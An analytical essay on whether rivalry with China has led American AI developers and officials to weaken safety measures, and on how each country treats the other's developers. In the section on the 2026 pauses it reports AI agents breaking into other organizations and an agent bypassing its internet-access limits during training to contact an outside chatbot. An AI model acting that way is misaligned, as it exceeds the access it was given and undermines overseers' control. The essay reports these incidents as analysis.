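A better experiment would have to vary the competitor's nationality. For example, experimenters could recruit Americans and tell some that their competitor was American and others that their competitor was Chinese. The competitor's moves would have to be the same in both cases, or players might be reacting to different behavior. The experimenters could avoid deceiving anyone by recording games in both countries and using pairs of recordings with identical moves. They could then repeat the experiment with Chinese players.

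Nationality alone would not be enough, because people might treat a foreign partner worse even when there was nothing to win. Some players should therefore have a partner but no prize for finishing first. Suppose that players chose unsafe development in these shares of rounds:

| Partner | No prize for finishing first | Prize for finishing first |
|---|---|---|
| American | 30% | 50% |
| Chinese | 32% | 60% |

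In this invented example, the prize adds 20 percentage points when the partner is American and 28 when the partner is Chinese. The extra 8 points would be the part of the race effect that depends on the partner being foreign. The 2-point difference between the two partners without a prize would reflect ordinary distrust or dislike.

Such an experiment would need many more people. The results from Fernández Domingos and Han imply that players' rates of unsafe choices had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. With that much variation, the experiment would need about 1,100 players to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an extra effect of 8 points.

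Experiments should also vary the size of the gap by randomly assigning players to start ahead, level or behind. *Racing to the Precipice* and Stafford and colleagues disagree about whether close races are the most dangerous, and this would help to settle the question.

Who bears the harm would also matter. An experiment could vary whether a setback costs only the player who caused it, wipes out both players' earnings, or destroys money set aside for someone outside the game. *Racing to the Precipice* implies that shared harm makes players who are behind more willing to gamble, but people might become more careful if their mistakes could hurt others.

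Online players competing for £2 are very different from officials deciding national policy. RAND could partly address this by changing one fact in Two Moonshots. Some groups would hear that China had started the $200 billion program, and others that Britain had. If officials recommended the same measures in both cases, they would seem to care more about being first than about who the rival was. If they wanted to speed up only against China, a third version in which China spent the same sum on factory robots instead of AGI could test whether the goal mattered.

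## Whether developers and governments have relaxed safety because of a foreign rival

OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened safety promises since 2025, and both gave competition as a reason. Their explanations could apply equally to American or Chinese competitors. American officials, by contrast, often name China when they explain why they won't force companies to slow down.

A stated reason may not be the real one, especially when it makes a decision look patriotic or unavoidable. A foreign rival is less likely to be the real reason if safety measures began to loosen before it became a serious threat, or if domestic competition or the decision-maker's existing views would have been enough to loosen them.

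### OpenAI's clause on careless competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tests whether its models could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. When OpenAI announced the April 2025 revision, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

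The argument for such a clause is that one company's caution achieves little if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere. If anyone can download a model that gives detailed help with an attack, a criminal whom OpenAI refuses to help will use that model instead. But OpenAI would judge for itself how much risk an adjustment added, and Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism.

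Under the clause, one company's weak safeguards can also lead others to weaken theirs. Suppose two companies have safeguards that rate 8 out of 10 and follow OpenAI's rule, and a third releases a dangerous model with safeguards that rate 3. The first two may now drop to 4, although neither would have done so if the third had stayed at 8. They can't then use each other's cuts to justify going lower, because each has to remain more protective than the competitor it is responding to.

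The condition applies regardless of a developer's nationality. DeepSeek had released R1 three months earlier, so OpenAI may have been thinking of China, but it was also competing with Google, Meta and xAI. A Chinese company could still be the first to meet the condition, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and people can run them without the developer's supervision. The wording permits OpenAI to weaken safeguards, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has done so.

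### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, sets out the safeguards that models need as they become more dangerous. Anthropic had committed to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of the policy drops this commitment (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

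The promise always had an exception, though many people took it to be unconditional. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version widened the exception to cases where another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

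The main change in 2026 was therefore to Anthropic's starting point. According to Williams and Freund, the company used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors were careless. It now begins with weaker commitments and will do more if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. Both policies would often lead to the same decision if Anthropic always knew what its competitors were doing. But the company admits that it will often lack this information, and the starting point then matters a great deal.

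Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason for the change. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

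Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons in its announcement. It wrote that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it also lacked strong evidence that the risk was high. It added that one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards for more powerful models alone. Williams and Freund add that the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so could have forced it to stop.

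Fear of China does not explain the details of the revision very well. The revision turns Anthropic's commitment to protect against theft by state-level attackers into a recommendation for the whole industry. A company preoccupied with a Chinese rival would presumably have kept that commitment above all others. Cost and difficulty are better explanations, especially since Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and still plans ambitious security research.

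The policy also has an appendix on competitors, which Anthropic kept in the July 2026 version. In version 3.0, the appendix covers models that could replace or greatly speed up the work of large, top-level research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can contain the risk of catastrophe or loses its lead. If all the competitors at or near that level have strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

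American competitors alone could keep Anthropic's promise about a lead from ever taking effect. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could seldom be sure it was alone at its level, even if China had no AI industry. A Chinese developer could matter more to the promise about matching safeguards. If OpenAI and Google had excellent safeguards but DeepSeek was about to reach the same level without them, Anthropic would no longer have to delay under this promise.

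China may also have influenced the policy indirectly, if fear of China led US officials to neglect safety. Anthropic complained of an "anti-regulatory political climate" and wrote that government policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth. But China had this indirect influence only if fear of China kept the federal government from acting and Anthropic would have kept its promise had the government acted. If each condition has a 50% chance of being true, and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 25%.

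### How OpenAI shortened its tests

OpenAI was already testing its models much faster before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese competition a major public concern. The company allowed six months to test GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. In May 2024, its safety team had one week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks.

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* relays a Washington Post report that members of the testing team felt pressure to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. According to the Post article as carried by the Sun Journal, a member of OpenAI's preparedness team said a week was enough for the tests but acknowledged that the schedule had been tight.

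The Sun Journal also quotes William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI in February 2024. He described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet the company's planned release dates. None of these accounts mentions China. They describe a company trying to meet a date it had set itself, and the simplest explanation is commercial competition or poor planning.

The change from six months to a week probably exaggerates how much OpenAI cut its testing. The week covered one set of tests, whereas the six months may have included other safety work. Testers also work faster as they gain experience and automate some tasks. But greater efficiency alone doesn't easily explain why some staff thought the process had failed.

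In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine new models. Other outlets, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), repeated the report but disagreed on which rival was responsible. City AM said OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) emphasized open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek.

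DeepSeek may have added to the pressure in 2025, but it can hardly have caused the rush over GPT-4o, eight months before R1 came out. Attributing the later cuts to testing to China would require evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests further after January 2025 and would not have done so in response to Google or xAI. A manager's message moving a release forward because of R1 would be much stronger evidence than a journalist's list of competitors.

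### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, both American developers, stopped training some of their models in 2026 despite the competition with China. Fear of losing to China therefore did not outweigh every other concern for these companies.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

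OpenAI halted work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had bypassed limits on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run and said it would pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models. A few days later, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests.

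These decisions are evidence against a strong race effect because OpenAI accepted a definite loss of time while its rivals were free to continue. Two weeks is about 8 percent of a six-month lead over China and about 15 percent of a three-month lead over an American competitor. OpenAI slowed down by itself, though only for weeks, after the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested around the time of Anthropic's policy change in February that no company could do so without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

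But rivalry could still have shortened the pauses. Suppose OpenAI stopped for two weeks but would have stopped for six without competitors. Competition would then have cut the pause by four weeks, and some of that might have been due to China. Nobody outside the company can observe how long it would otherwise have waited.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. A company whose agents break into other firms can expect lawsuits and investigations, and few customers want an agent that ignores its instructions. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team, but if an accident in its model harms only the team that causes it, the leader is more careful. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of how companies would treat a danger that falls mostly on other people, such as a model that makes biological weapons easier to build.

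Employees also pushed for more caution. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation. He accused the companies of competing to build self-improving superintelligence without enough assurance that they could control it, according to Infobae's *El presidente de la Cámara de Representantes de EEUU alertó que frenar* (2026). His complaint was about competition between two American companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, but thought the risk was manageable.

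### Why incidents had to come first

A pause is certain to set a developer back, but its benefit is hard to see before something goes wrong. Anthropic's trouble with biological tests shows why. When results can't establish whether a model is safe or dangerous, managers can interpret them to suit the release schedule. A break-in at another company is much less ambiguous. It also gives engineers a specific fault to fix, so they have some idea of when they can resume work.

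The simplified version of the model by Roussel and colleagues can show how an incident might change a developer's decision. Let *r* be the risk that racing causes a disaster, and suppose that a disaster is as bad as victory is good. If the rival pauses, racing is worth

(1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r

and pausing is worth 0.50. At a risk of 15 percent, racing is worth 0.70, so the developer races. Once it believes the risk is above 25 percent, it does better by pausing. An incident doesn't make the technology more dangerous, but it can raise the developer's estimate from one side of that line to the other.

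If the rival keeps racing, however, a developer in this model always does better by racing too, because pausing gives up the prize without preventing the disaster. An incident is therefore most likely to bring about a pause when it alarms all the competitors. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had incidents, which may have made both companies think they had less to lose by pausing.

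No such understanding existed with Chinese developers, but the American companies paused anyway. Their managers may have thought that, with a lead of about half a year, they could pause for a few weeks and stay ahead. That would support the view that a lead lets developers take time for safety. Or the managers may have been thinking mainly about their legal problems and customers, and hardly considered China.

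### The argument against rules

Companies can also take more risk because governments decline to stop them. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. This belief makes sense only if moving faster produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers down, and the lead is worth more to national security than the rules. Abiri rejects all three assumptions.

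He doubts that a lead can last because the gap between the test scores of American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. Such figures probably exaggerate how far China has caught up, but he is right that new abilities spread within months. Even so, a country can stay ahead for years if it keeps developing new ones, as the United States has. Chinese models have matched one American model after another, but they have still trailed by about seven months on average since 2023.

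Abiri relies largely on research into environmental law to assess whether rules slow companies down. Studies have found that environmental rules generally have little effect on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. This is consistent with Scott Alexander's estimate that the main American safety laws would add only 1 to 2 percent to training costs. The environmental research is a weaker argument for rules that make companies wait for months, because AI companies are competing on speed.

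Abiri also argues that deregulation makes a country less secure. Without checks, AI could soon help adversaries with cyberattacks and disinformation, and later help small groups make biological weapons. Eventually, developers might deploy systems they can't control. Because AI spreads quickly, a hostile state or criminal group could use dangerous abilities that American companies had rushed to release.

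His American examples show how widely people use China as an argument against rules. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to adopt European-style regulation. OpenAI told the federal government that state rules could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership instead. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. That warning had nothing to do with AI safety, which suggests that companies use the argument against any rule they dislike.

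But people also use rivalry to argue for oversight. Anthropic asked the government both to build the capacity to assess any powerful AI system quickly and to remove barriers to rapid deployment. Abiri finds that Republicans and Democrats agree on staying ahead of China, but Democrats are more likely to say that well-designed safeguards would help. Since both parties face the same rival, their disagreement about rules must have another cause. Rivalry might still make both parties more reluctant to regulate.

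OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in 2025, but Reuters reported on September 9, 2026 that the company was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Chinese competitors had become stronger in the meantime, so fear of them can't explain the change. The summer's incidents are a more likely cause, although OpenAI might also have preferred one national law to many state ones.

Abiri finds a similar pattern in China. President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology and called for China to master advanced chips and basic software. Scholars also point to China's 2023 rules on generative AI. In the final version, officials dropped the draft's general requirement for a license before release and its unrealistic demand for truthful output. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, argues that lenient rules may give Chinese companies a short-term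 advantage over American and European ones.

The evidence that rivalry caused this leniency is thin. Abiri himself notes that officials in Beijing deliberate in secret, so scholars must infer their motives from speeches and successive drafts. Officials could have dropped a license requirement simply to help a new industry grow. They also kept security assessments and political controls, and Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" at the same 2025 session.

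### What Washington decided

Trump repealed President Biden's order on AI safeguards soon after taking office in January 2025, calling its requirements onerous and a threat to American technological leadership. He issued a replacement on January 23, a few days before DeepSeek's R1 unsettled American markets, so R1 probably had little influence on it. The new order required an AI Action Plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

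The repeal is a plausible example of a race effect, because it removed safeguards with the stated aim of staying ahead. But a new president who disliked regulation and his predecessor's policies might have done the same without a Chinese competitor. Axadle's *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings* notes that the Trump administration has generally favored light regulation across industries, including those where China is a small part of the argument for it.

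Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, gave the clearest statement that China was a reason not to act. On September 13, 2026, a day after Amodei called for slower progress, he told CNN that Congress couldn't impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us", according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question as Industry Calls*. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) also reports that he wanted Congress to resist an emergency measure.

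Yet Johnson did not object to companies slowing down by choice. If the leading developers all did so, China would gain as much ground as it would under a law requiring the same delay. Opposition to hasty regulation explains his distinction better than fear of China alone. An emergency law could be clumsier and harder to reverse than an agreement between companies, with or without a foreign rival.

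Johnson softened his position within hours. In a second interview, with NBC, he asked for strict regulation to keep AI under control, as long as it didn't stifle American innovation, Infobae reports. He proposed a meeting with the heads of the leading companies. His words are good evidence that rivalry makes an emergency halt harder to pass, but not that it rules out all regulation.

According to TheWrap, Trump replied to Amodei that he wanted to preserve the American lead and that critics were warning about things that wouldn't happen. The second reason would apply even if the US had no competitors, so it is hard to tell how much rivalry with China influenced him.

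Both men continued to favor voluntary measures. In early August 2026, the government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before release, although Axadle says its scope and requirements remained unclear. On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit noted that it was not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

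The accord could reduce pressure between American companies, since each has some assurance that the others will keep similar controls. But in the model from *To regulate or not*, inspections matter because developers caught cutting corners lose their earnings. Under the accord, an auditor can find a violation, but the company faces no legal penalty, so a company that suspects its competitors of cheating still has a reason to cheat too.

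### Laws that passed anyway

In May 2025, the House passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Abiri reports that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI race to China without the ban. The ban never became law, and California and New York passed their own safety laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

These laws are further evidence that the race argument doesn't always persuade lawmakers. California's politicians regulated AI despite hearing the same warnings as those in Washington. Few places would lose more if safety rules caused the US to lose the industry to China, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state.

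But the laws mostly require companies to plan, test and report, which delays them very little. Someone who was quite worried about China could still support them, as Alexander's estimate suggests. It would be much harder for that person to support a law forcing every developer to wait three months before releasing a model, and no state has passed one. The race argument may therefore have more effect on how strict the rules are than on whether a state adopts any.

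For each case, the following table shows the rival that people cited at the time and how strong the evidence is that a foreign rival reduced safety.

| Case | Rival cited | Evidence that a foreign rival reduced safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's short tests of GPT-4o, 2024 | Neither | Very weak |
| OpenAI's short tests, 2025 | Domestic in one account, foreign in another | Weak |
| OpenAI's competitor clause, 2025 | Any developer | Weak |
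| Anthropic's dropped promise to pause, 2026 | Any developer | Weak, but stronger if fear of China blocked federal rules |
| Training pauses and shelved release, 2026 | Neither | Points against a strong effect |
| China's looser final rules, 2023 | Neither openly | Weak |
| Trump's repeal of Biden's safeguards, 2025 | Foreign | Moderate |
| Johnson's opposition to an emergency moratorium, 2026 | Foreign | Moderate |
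| Safety laws in California and New York | Foreign, by opponents of state rules | Points against a strong effect |

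## How companies and officials treat foreign developers

Insulting a foreign developer or excluding it because of its nationality is hostile. Responding to something the developer did is different, as long as a domestic developer would get the same response. American and Chinese measures often combine these elements, so each element has to be judged separately.

### Who may use American models

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred any organization, wherever it operates, from using its models if companies in unsupported regions own more than 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). If Alibaba owned 60 percent of a startup in Singapore, the startup would lose access to Claude, while a California company founded and owned by a Chinese citizen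 would keep it. The rule therefore concerns who controls a company, not where its staff were born, but it applies to companies that have done nothing wrong.

Anthropic argued in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese law can force businesses to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these businesses find it hard to refuse even when they operate abroad. On this view, a company's nationality matters because it shows which government has power over it. American law can also compel companies to give data to intelligence agencies, so Chinese officials could defend a ban on Claude on similar grounds.

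The rule also covers companies controlled from Russia, Iran and North Korea, as The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports. None of those countries has a laboratory close to the American frontier, so a wish to stay ahead in AI can hardly explain their inclusion. Ordinary security competition explains it better. With China, Anthropic also wanted to prevent an American adversary from advancing in AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

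Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) describes Anthropic's ban on these sales as the first of its kind from an American AI company. The Financial Times reported that the ban would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that cared only about this year's sales would not have adopted it, but a company might give up this revenue to protect a larger business if it expected some of these customers to copy its models.

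### Bans on DeepSeek's app

Several governments restricted DeepSeek's app within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, for different reasons. Italy's data protection authority blocked it after DeepSeek claimed that European law did not apply to the company. South Korea's privacy regulator stopped new downloads in February and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed its practices. Both regulators objected to DeepSeek's conduct, which the company could correct. The Italian authority had also temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, so it did not single out Chinese companies.

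Texas banned DeepSeek's app from government devices along with other Chinese apps, and Governor Greg Abbott said he would not let the Chinese Communist Party infiltrate the state's infrastructure. DeepSeek could not have ended that ban by changing its privacy policy. Australia also banned the app from government devices, but said it was responding to a security risk, not the app's country of origin. The security risk and the country of origin are hard to separate, since much of the risk came from DeepSeek storing users' data in China.

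Open-weight models make it easier to tell what a government is worried about. Someone who runs DeepSeek's model on their own computer sends nothing to China, so a government that only wants to protect data can ban the app and still allow the downloaded model. A government would need another reason to ban both, such as fear of hidden flaws in the model or a wish to hold back a competitor.

### What American companies say Chinese ones copied

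In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries, far fewer than the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint. Anthropic's figure averages about 670 exchanges for each of the 24,000 accounts it called fraudulent. A busy programmer could reach that within weeks, so Anthropic's case depends on signs that many of the accounts were connected. Outsiders can't check those signs without the companies' records.

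In April, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios told federal agencies that mostly China-based groups were using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. He also said legitimate distillation was important to open innovation, which suggests that he objected to how Moonshot had behaved. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, was harsher, calling the alleged distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property", according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026).

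Some of the evidence about K3 was public. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found that the model introduced itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that text written by Claude reached K3's training data. But Moonshot could have picked up that text from the web, and the name doesn't show which version of Claude wrote it.

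Moonshot had made no official comment by July 23, according to ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026). One of its employees, Randy Xian, pointed out that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. His reply is convincing against the charge that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, but less so if Moonshot used Fable to improve a nearly finished K3, because that last stage of training can be much shorter.

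Other AI experts said on X that "theft" was the wrong word because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. They may be right about the law, but a company that opens thousands of accounts under false names is still deceiving the seller. American developers are in an awkward position to complain about copying, though. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that authors, artists and news organizations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

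### The September report

On September 8, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. They listed the American models each company had allegedly copied and described how each hid its requests. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives examples. StepFun allegedly pooled its employees' accounts and spread the work among them. MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product, and switched its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If Chinese companies can move that fast, the 15-day gap between Fable and K3 is a weaker defense for Moonshot.

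The dates are a bigger problem for the case against DeepSeek. According to SecureWorld's summary, DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 to train V3 and R1, which it built on V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it can't have contributed to the original version of either model, though it could have contributed to later updates of V3. The dates also matter for the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek published that figure in December 2024, so only copying before then could make it misleading. The agencies do say that the copying began in late 2024, but most of the models on SecureWorld's list are too recent to support this.

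DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, in material accompanying its *Nature* paper on R1. It said it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on synthetic data, but some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This might explain some resemblance between V3 and OpenAI's models, but not organized campaigns against Claude and Grok, if the agencies' account of those is correct.

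The agencies thought Beijing probably knew what the companies were doing, but SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the Chinese state had organized it. The difference between knowing and organizing matters for judging hostility, because a government that holds six companies responsible for their own conduct has less reason to restrict hundreds of others.

China's Commerce Ministry replied for all six the next day. It called the accusations baseless and said that American companies distill Chinese models too, according to a translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). This comparison leaves out that DeepSeek released R1 under a license that lets anyone distill it, while American companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs.

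The ministry had a better point when it complained that some American companies put broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements and that Washington was endorsing them. A French bank can buy access to Claude, but a Chinese bank that wants to use it to check invoices has to hide its location. Some of the concealment that Americans cite as evidence of bad intentions therefore results from the exclusion. But the exclusion doesn't explain why anyone would send up to millions of queries on a single topic, which the agencies also allege.

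The American complaint was partly that distillation could shrink the US lead. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, warning that distillation campaigns "threaten to close the gap" with American companies. Fraud would be wrong whether or not it helped China catch up, so his concern about the gap seems to reflect rivalry as well as a response to misconduct. Just Security warns that the copied abilities could reach China's armed forces and intelligence services, which would be a concern regardless of who is ahead.

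The agencies advised companies to give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. SecureWorld warns that companies might mistake a large, legitimate customer for a distiller. If detection systems treat a connection to China as suspicious, honest Chinese-speaking customers abroad could unknowingly pay for worse answers.

### Why Washington did not blacklist DeepSeek

Officials spoke more harshly about Chinese developers than they acted. By June 2026 a panel of US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that makes it very hard to buy American technology. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The rivalry was no weaker that summer, when Chinese models were catching up, so officials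 evidently had other concerns too, such as trade and relations with Xi Jinping.

In November the Commerce Department blacklisted a unit of Alibaba in Singapore and six other companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting AI chips. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that Alibaba denied ever diverting restricted chips. The department did not have to prove an offense, because it could list a company for what it might do. Such a decision falls between responding to what a company has done and excluding it for its nationality, since officials with little evidence about a company may judge its future conduct by its owners.

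### How China treats American developers

China's internet filters block ChatGPT, so most people there could not easily use it even if OpenAI allowed them to. Because American and Chinese restrictions overlap, removing only one side's restrictions would change little.

Beijing has also restricted its own people and companies. It has reportedly advised AI leaders to avoid the United States, partly for fear that Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. That fear has some basis, because in 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at the request of the United States. Trump then said he might intervene in her case if it helped him get a trade deal. So the advice is partly a response to American conduct, but it also keeps Chinese researchers away from people who could reassure them.

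In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. That September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip. Such an order would make sense whether the government feared sabotage or wanted to create customers for Huawei. China has also scrutinized the sale of an AI company. In January 2026, its Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singapore company with Chinese founders, complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment.

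Chinese officials and state media direct most of their hostile rhetoric at Washington rather than at particular laboratories. In its reply to the September report, the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony" and a monopoly on computing power. It also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In the same statement, the ministry offered "constructive and professional" talks about AI.

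The Global Times went further when Americans began to argue about slowing down. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese commentators who thought that Amodei, who wanted to slow down, and Mike Johnson, who opposed a moratorium, both wanted to contain China. They had some basis for this, since Amodei did ask for tighter chip controls and Johnson did cite China. But if both positions count as containment, almost nothing an American could propose would be evidence against that view. One commentator, Ma Jihua, also said that no company would actually slow down, although OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their training a few weeks earlier.

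The Foreign Ministry's response was milder. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would harm global governance of AI, and called for open development. Commentary in a state newspaper shows what the authorities want readers to think, but it may be a poor guide to what officials say in private.

### What people who shape AI policy believe

Amadori and colleagues sorted published statements by AI experts and company leaders into three doctrines, which imply different attitudes to foreign developers. People who hold the dominance doctrine expect whoever builds superintelligence first to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. To them, a foreign laboratory is a threat however well it behaves, because it might be first. According to the extinction doctrine, humanity would lose control of such a system, which makes a domestic laboratory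 as dangerous as a foreign one. People who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economy or the balance of military power, so to them a foreign developer is mainly a commercial competitor.

People can believe that a lead in AI will last without being hostile to foreign developers. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for others to catch up. That prediction applies to companies in general. Hostility toward China also requires the belief that a Chinese winner would be worse than an American one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds that belief, and wrote in September that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports.

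This kind of classification shows which opinions exist, but not how many officials hold them or whether hostility has grown. To measure that, researchers could take every congressional hearing on AI since, say, 2017 and have two people independently label each mention of a foreign developer. The labels would distinguish complaints about conduct, nationality and the American lead. Andersen's warning would need two labels, one for conduct and one for the lead.

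### How allied developers fare

France's leading AI company, Mistral, can buy access to American models, and Microsoft invested in it in 2024. It could still be penalized for misconduct. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off access to Claude even for OpenAI, another American company, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms while using Claude Code. OpenAI said that testing other companies' systems was normal in the industry. No security agency named OpenAI in a public warning, but nobody had accused it of using thousands of fake accounts either. The contrast with the treatment of Chinese developers therefore reflects a difference in alleged conduct as well as nationality.

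Comparing China with France also doesn't separate the possible reasons for treating their developers differently. France is an ally and a democracy, and its best models are too far behind to threaten the American lead, so even a government that cared only about winning would leave the French developer Mistral alone. A better comparison would be an ally whose developers were about to overtake American ones, but no such ally exists in AI.

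In the 1980s Japan was a close ally of the United States but was overtaking it in chips. In 1987 the Japanese company Fujitsu dropped a plan to buy control of Fairchild, a California chipmaker, after senior American officials objected on grounds of national security. Fairchild already had a foreign owner, Schlumberger, which had French roots, so the officials were not simply against foreign ownership. Japan's progress in chips seems to have been enough to make a Japanese buyer unwelcome. The episode suggests that technological rivalry can produce hostility toward a country that is not a military enemy, although the hostility toward Japan was much milder than what Chinese companies face.

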